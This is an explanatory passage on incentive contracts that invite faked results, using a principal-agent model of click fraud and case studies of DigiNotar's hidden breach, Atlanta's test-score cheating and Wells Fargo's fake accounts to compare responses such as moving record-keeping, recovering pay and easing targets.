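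For example, suppose the supplier's satisfaction is the square root of his pay, working lowers it by 1 unit, and he could earn 100 elsewhere without working. The table lists the cheapest contracts that get him to work.

| Result | Pay if nobody can fake B | Pay if the supplier can fake B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 |
| B | 132.25 | 100 |
| C | 132.25 | 169 |
| Average cost to the shop | 121.50 | 123 |

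If the shop used the middle column when B could be faked, the supplier would do nothing, send a fake B and collect 132.25. The shop therefore can't pay more for B than for A, even though a genuine B is just as good a sign of work as C. It has to put the whole reward on C. Since a hard-working supplier gets C only a third of the time, his pay becomes riskier, and the shop has to pay him 1.50 more on average even though no fraud takes place.

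Paying less than 100 for A, the worst result, would not save the shop any money, because the supplier would turn every A into a fake B and still collect 100. The shop would also know less about what had happened.

The general model covers many periods and any number of possible results. Where the agent isn't tempted to hide a result, his pay follows

1/u′(pay now) = 1/u′(pay last time) + μ × good news − ν × suspicion

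u′ is how much the agent values one more dollar. It falls as his pay rises, so a larger left-hand side means higher pay. *Good news* measures how much more likely the result becomes when the agent works a little harder, relative to how likely it already was. *Suspicion* is the probability that faking would produce this result, divided by the probability that honest work would. The weight μ is larger when it is harder to make the agent work, and ν is larger when it is harder to stop him from faking.

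If 30% of fake clicks come from data centres but only 0.1% of real ones do, a click from a data centre has a suspicion of 300, and a click from anywhere else has a suspicion of about 0.7. The shop can pay less for a suspicious click without proving that it is fake.

The contract must pay a supplier less for some suspicious results than for no result. If every fake paid more than reporting nothing, a supplier with nothing to report would always send one. Clausen thinks this roughly matches Google's practice of discarding suspicious clicks and expelling publishers who send too many. In 2006 Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, suggested instead to "let it happen", since advertisers would notice the bad clicks and offer less per click. But that lowers the price of every click, so honest publishers earn less because of the fraud and the cheats stay in business.

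Clausen's own solution is also hard on honest agents. If the contract works, nobody cheats, so everyone who earns less because of a suspicious result is innocent. The shop compensates them through higher pay for results nobody could fake, but a small supplier may go bankrupt before getting one. And the shop has to keep applying the rule even though it knows it is penalising honest people, because the faking would start again if it stopped.

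The contract also has to ignore how bad a result is if the agent could have hidden it. In July 2011, for example, DigiNotar, a Dutch company that certified the identity of websites, discovered that hackers had broken into its servers. Admitting this would have destroyed its reputation immediately, whereas hiding it might have had no consequences, so the company kept quiet and the next day advertised its certificates as among the most reliable in the field. By late August the hackers had used fake certificates to get into 300,000 Iranians' Google accounts, and in September DigiNotar went bankrupt. Clausen argues that web browsers or regulators should have made it safer for the company to disclose the break-in.

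A principal can punish bad news more severely when it is hard to hide. A break-in that dozens of employees know about is harder to keep secret than one that only the boss has noticed, so the company has less to gain from trying to hide it.

All this assumes that the principal knows what fakes look like. Clausen points out that if the principal doesn't, and few agents can fake anything, it can be cheaper to put up with some fraud than to distort everyone's pay.

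### Atlanta

In Atlanta, Georgia, teachers and principals falsified pupils' results on the state test for years. *Deal releases findings of Atlanta school probe* (Office of Governor Nathan Deal, 2011) reports that state investigators found cheating in 44 of the 56 schools they examined. They concluded that 178 educators had cheated, 82 of whom confessed. The investigators named pressure to meet targets as the main cause among several.

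Administrators offered money to encourage cheating and punished employees who refused, according to Courthouse News. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2011) reported that one teacher, who said she had cheated for fear of retaliation, told investigators the district was "run like the mob". Thousands of pupils suffered because children who appeared to have passed didn't get extra help.

The cheating went back to at least 2001, and the district ignored clear warnings in the winter of 2005–06. In an extract that The Atlanta Journal-Constitution published, the investigators wrote that the superintendent, Beverly Hall, and her senior staff "knew, or should have known" about the cheating.

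Common Dreams (2011) reported that Hall's interim successor, Erroll Davis, announced four reforms and vowed that the educators who had cheated would never teach in the city's public schools again. A grand jury indicted 35 people in 2013, including Hall, who died in 2015 without standing trial. That April a jury convicted 11 former educators of racketeering, a charge better known from cases against organised crime.

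The punishments can't explain why the cheating declined, because the number of erasures had already dropped on the 2010 test, a year before the investigators published their findings and five years before the verdicts. Teachers had presumably realised that someone was checking. The convictions may deter others, but teachers who changed answers in 2009 had seen eight years of cheating go unpunished, and they faced immediate danger from an angry principal.

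Changing who handled the answer sheets would have protected such a teacher better than the threat of prison. If outsiders collect the sheets as soon as the test ends, nobody can order her to alter them. New York ended its score inflation without putting anyone on trial, by having exams marked centrally.

### Wells Fargo's sales goals

Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), written for the bank's independent directors, describes how the bank dismissed employees for more than a decade before it changed their sales targets. Branch staff had to sell a certain number of products, such as checking accounts and credit cards, and the bank generally expected significant growth every year.

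The bonuses were modest. In early 2012 a banker with about nine qualifying sales a day could earn an extra $250 a quarter, and one with 13 could earn $800. But staff who missed their goals also risked bad reviews, humiliation and sometimes dismissal, and a threat to someone's job can create a very strong incentive even when the bonus is small. Staff whom the bank caught cheating mostly blamed this pressure and seldom mentioned the bonus. Their explanation may be partly self-serving, but the investigators found other evidence that supported it.

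Some of the accounts were real but useless. One branch manager had a husband with 21 accounts and a teenage daughter with 24. The bank tried to discourage such accounts by tracking the share of new accounts into which customers deposited more than a trivial amount. That share fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012. From 2010, district managers had to keep the share in their districts at 85% or risk losing part of their bonus.

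Some employees responded by faking the deposits. They moved a customer's money into a new account that the customer hadn't always authorised, or briefly put in their own money. Consultants later identified about 1.5 million accounts, opened between 2011 and 2015, where this might have happened. Some staff also entered false phone numbers so that the bank's customer surveys couldn't reach anyone who might give the branch a poor score.

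Wells Fargo's investigators counted 63 cases of sales gaming in 2000 and expected 680 in 2004. By 2013 the retail division was dismissing about 1% of its workforce a year for such offences. That figure included only the people the bank had caught. If it caught one cheat in five, for example, 5% of the workforce were cheating. The chief executive, John Stumpf, thought the 1% figure was good news because it seemed to mean that the other 99% were honest.

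Regional managers complained that the goals were too high, and senior executives assumed that they were bargaining for easier ones. Any principal faces this difficulty, because agents with a reasonable target would say the same. But the executives could have checked the share of accounts that were funded, which was falling. Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the division, had written in 2004 that a bank that rewarded staff for daily sales alone was "asking for trouble". In 2015 a regional manager who wanted to stop counting customers' second checking accounts was still predicting that "one day we will be asked why it was part of the goal process".

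In September 2016, regulators fined Wells Fargo $185 million, according to 6abc's *Wells Fargo details sales scandal findings* (2017). The public and the bank's directors then learned that it had dismissed about 5,300 employees over its sales practices. The bank abolished product sales goals that month and introduced bonuses based on customer service in January 2017.

The directors dismissed five senior executives and took back or cancelled more than $180 million in pay. Wells Fargo announced that the total included $47 million from Tolstedt and a further $28 million from Stumpf. Tolstedt lost only shares and options that she had not yet cashed in, so the bank could simply withhold them. This is in effect payment in arrears, and it is much easier than recovering a bonus that a branch employee has already spent.

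In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017. It lifted the limit in June 2025 and ended the accompanying order in March 2026. Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Free of Consent Orders for First Time in 15 Years* (2026) reported that this left the bank with no public consent orders for the first time in at least 15 years.

The bank may not have needed to abolish the goals to stop the fraud. The share of funded accounts began to recover in 2013, when the bank slowed the growth of its goals and began watching more closely how staff met them, and it passed 95% by 2016. Suspected fake deposits also fell from late 2013, so the recovery was probably real. The easing of the goals and the closer supervision may account for most of the improvement, but they came at about the same time, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

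### Choosing a response

| Response | What it achieves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Close the loophole | Stops a known trick without accusing anyone | Agents may find another |
| Recover the pay | Removes the profit | The money may be gone |
| Dismiss or prosecute | Removes known cheats and warns others | The next agent faces the same temptation |
| Move the record-keeping | Prevents falsification, whatever the motive | Doesn't stop neglect or coaching |
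| Lower or drop the target | Removes the pressure | Loses any useful effort the target produced |

Punishment makes the most sense when an agent knowingly falsified a record and could have done the job honestly. A supplier who invents visitors fits this description. The shop should refuse to pay him, recover what it can and stop buying from him.

If a supplier instead sent real people through pop-up windows, under a contract that asked only for "visitors", and admits it when the shop asks, the shop should normally pay the bill and change the contract. It doesn't have to hire him again, but it wrote the terms, and a supplier who loses his money for telling the truth will lie next time. Clausen makes this argument for leniency, and it applies even if the supplier knew that the shop wanted something better.

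If large numbers of agents falsify records, the principal should suspect that the target is too hard. She can first ask how many could have met it honestly. Suppose a bank has 100 employees, ten of whom are willing to cheat. It dismisses everyone who misses the target, along with the one in five cheats it catches. The cheats always meet the target, so eight of them keep their jobs that year. The number of honest employees who keep theirs depends on how hard the target is.

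| Honest staff who can meet the target | Honest staff left | Cheats left | Share who cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81 | 8 | 9% |
| 30% | 27 | 8 | 23% |
| 10% | 9 | 8 | 47% |

The bank slowly gets rid of its cheats if the target is easy, but if the target is nearly impossible, it gets rid of its honest staff instead. Almost half of those left are then cheats, even though nobody has become less honest. If the bank then promotes its best sellers, as Wells Fargo often did, many of the new managers will have learned to cheat and may expect others to cheat too. Even if the bank caught half of the cheats, they would still make up more than a third of the remaining staff under the hardest target.

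A bad target doesn't excuse everyone who works under it. Wells Fargo's directors dismissed the regional heads who had pushed hardest for sales, and treated senior managers more leniently if they had really tried to challenge the goals. That seems right, and it gives managers a reason to speak up. A branch employee who forged a signature to keep her job did something wrong too, but dismissing her while keeping the goal mostly leaves her replacement facing the same choice.
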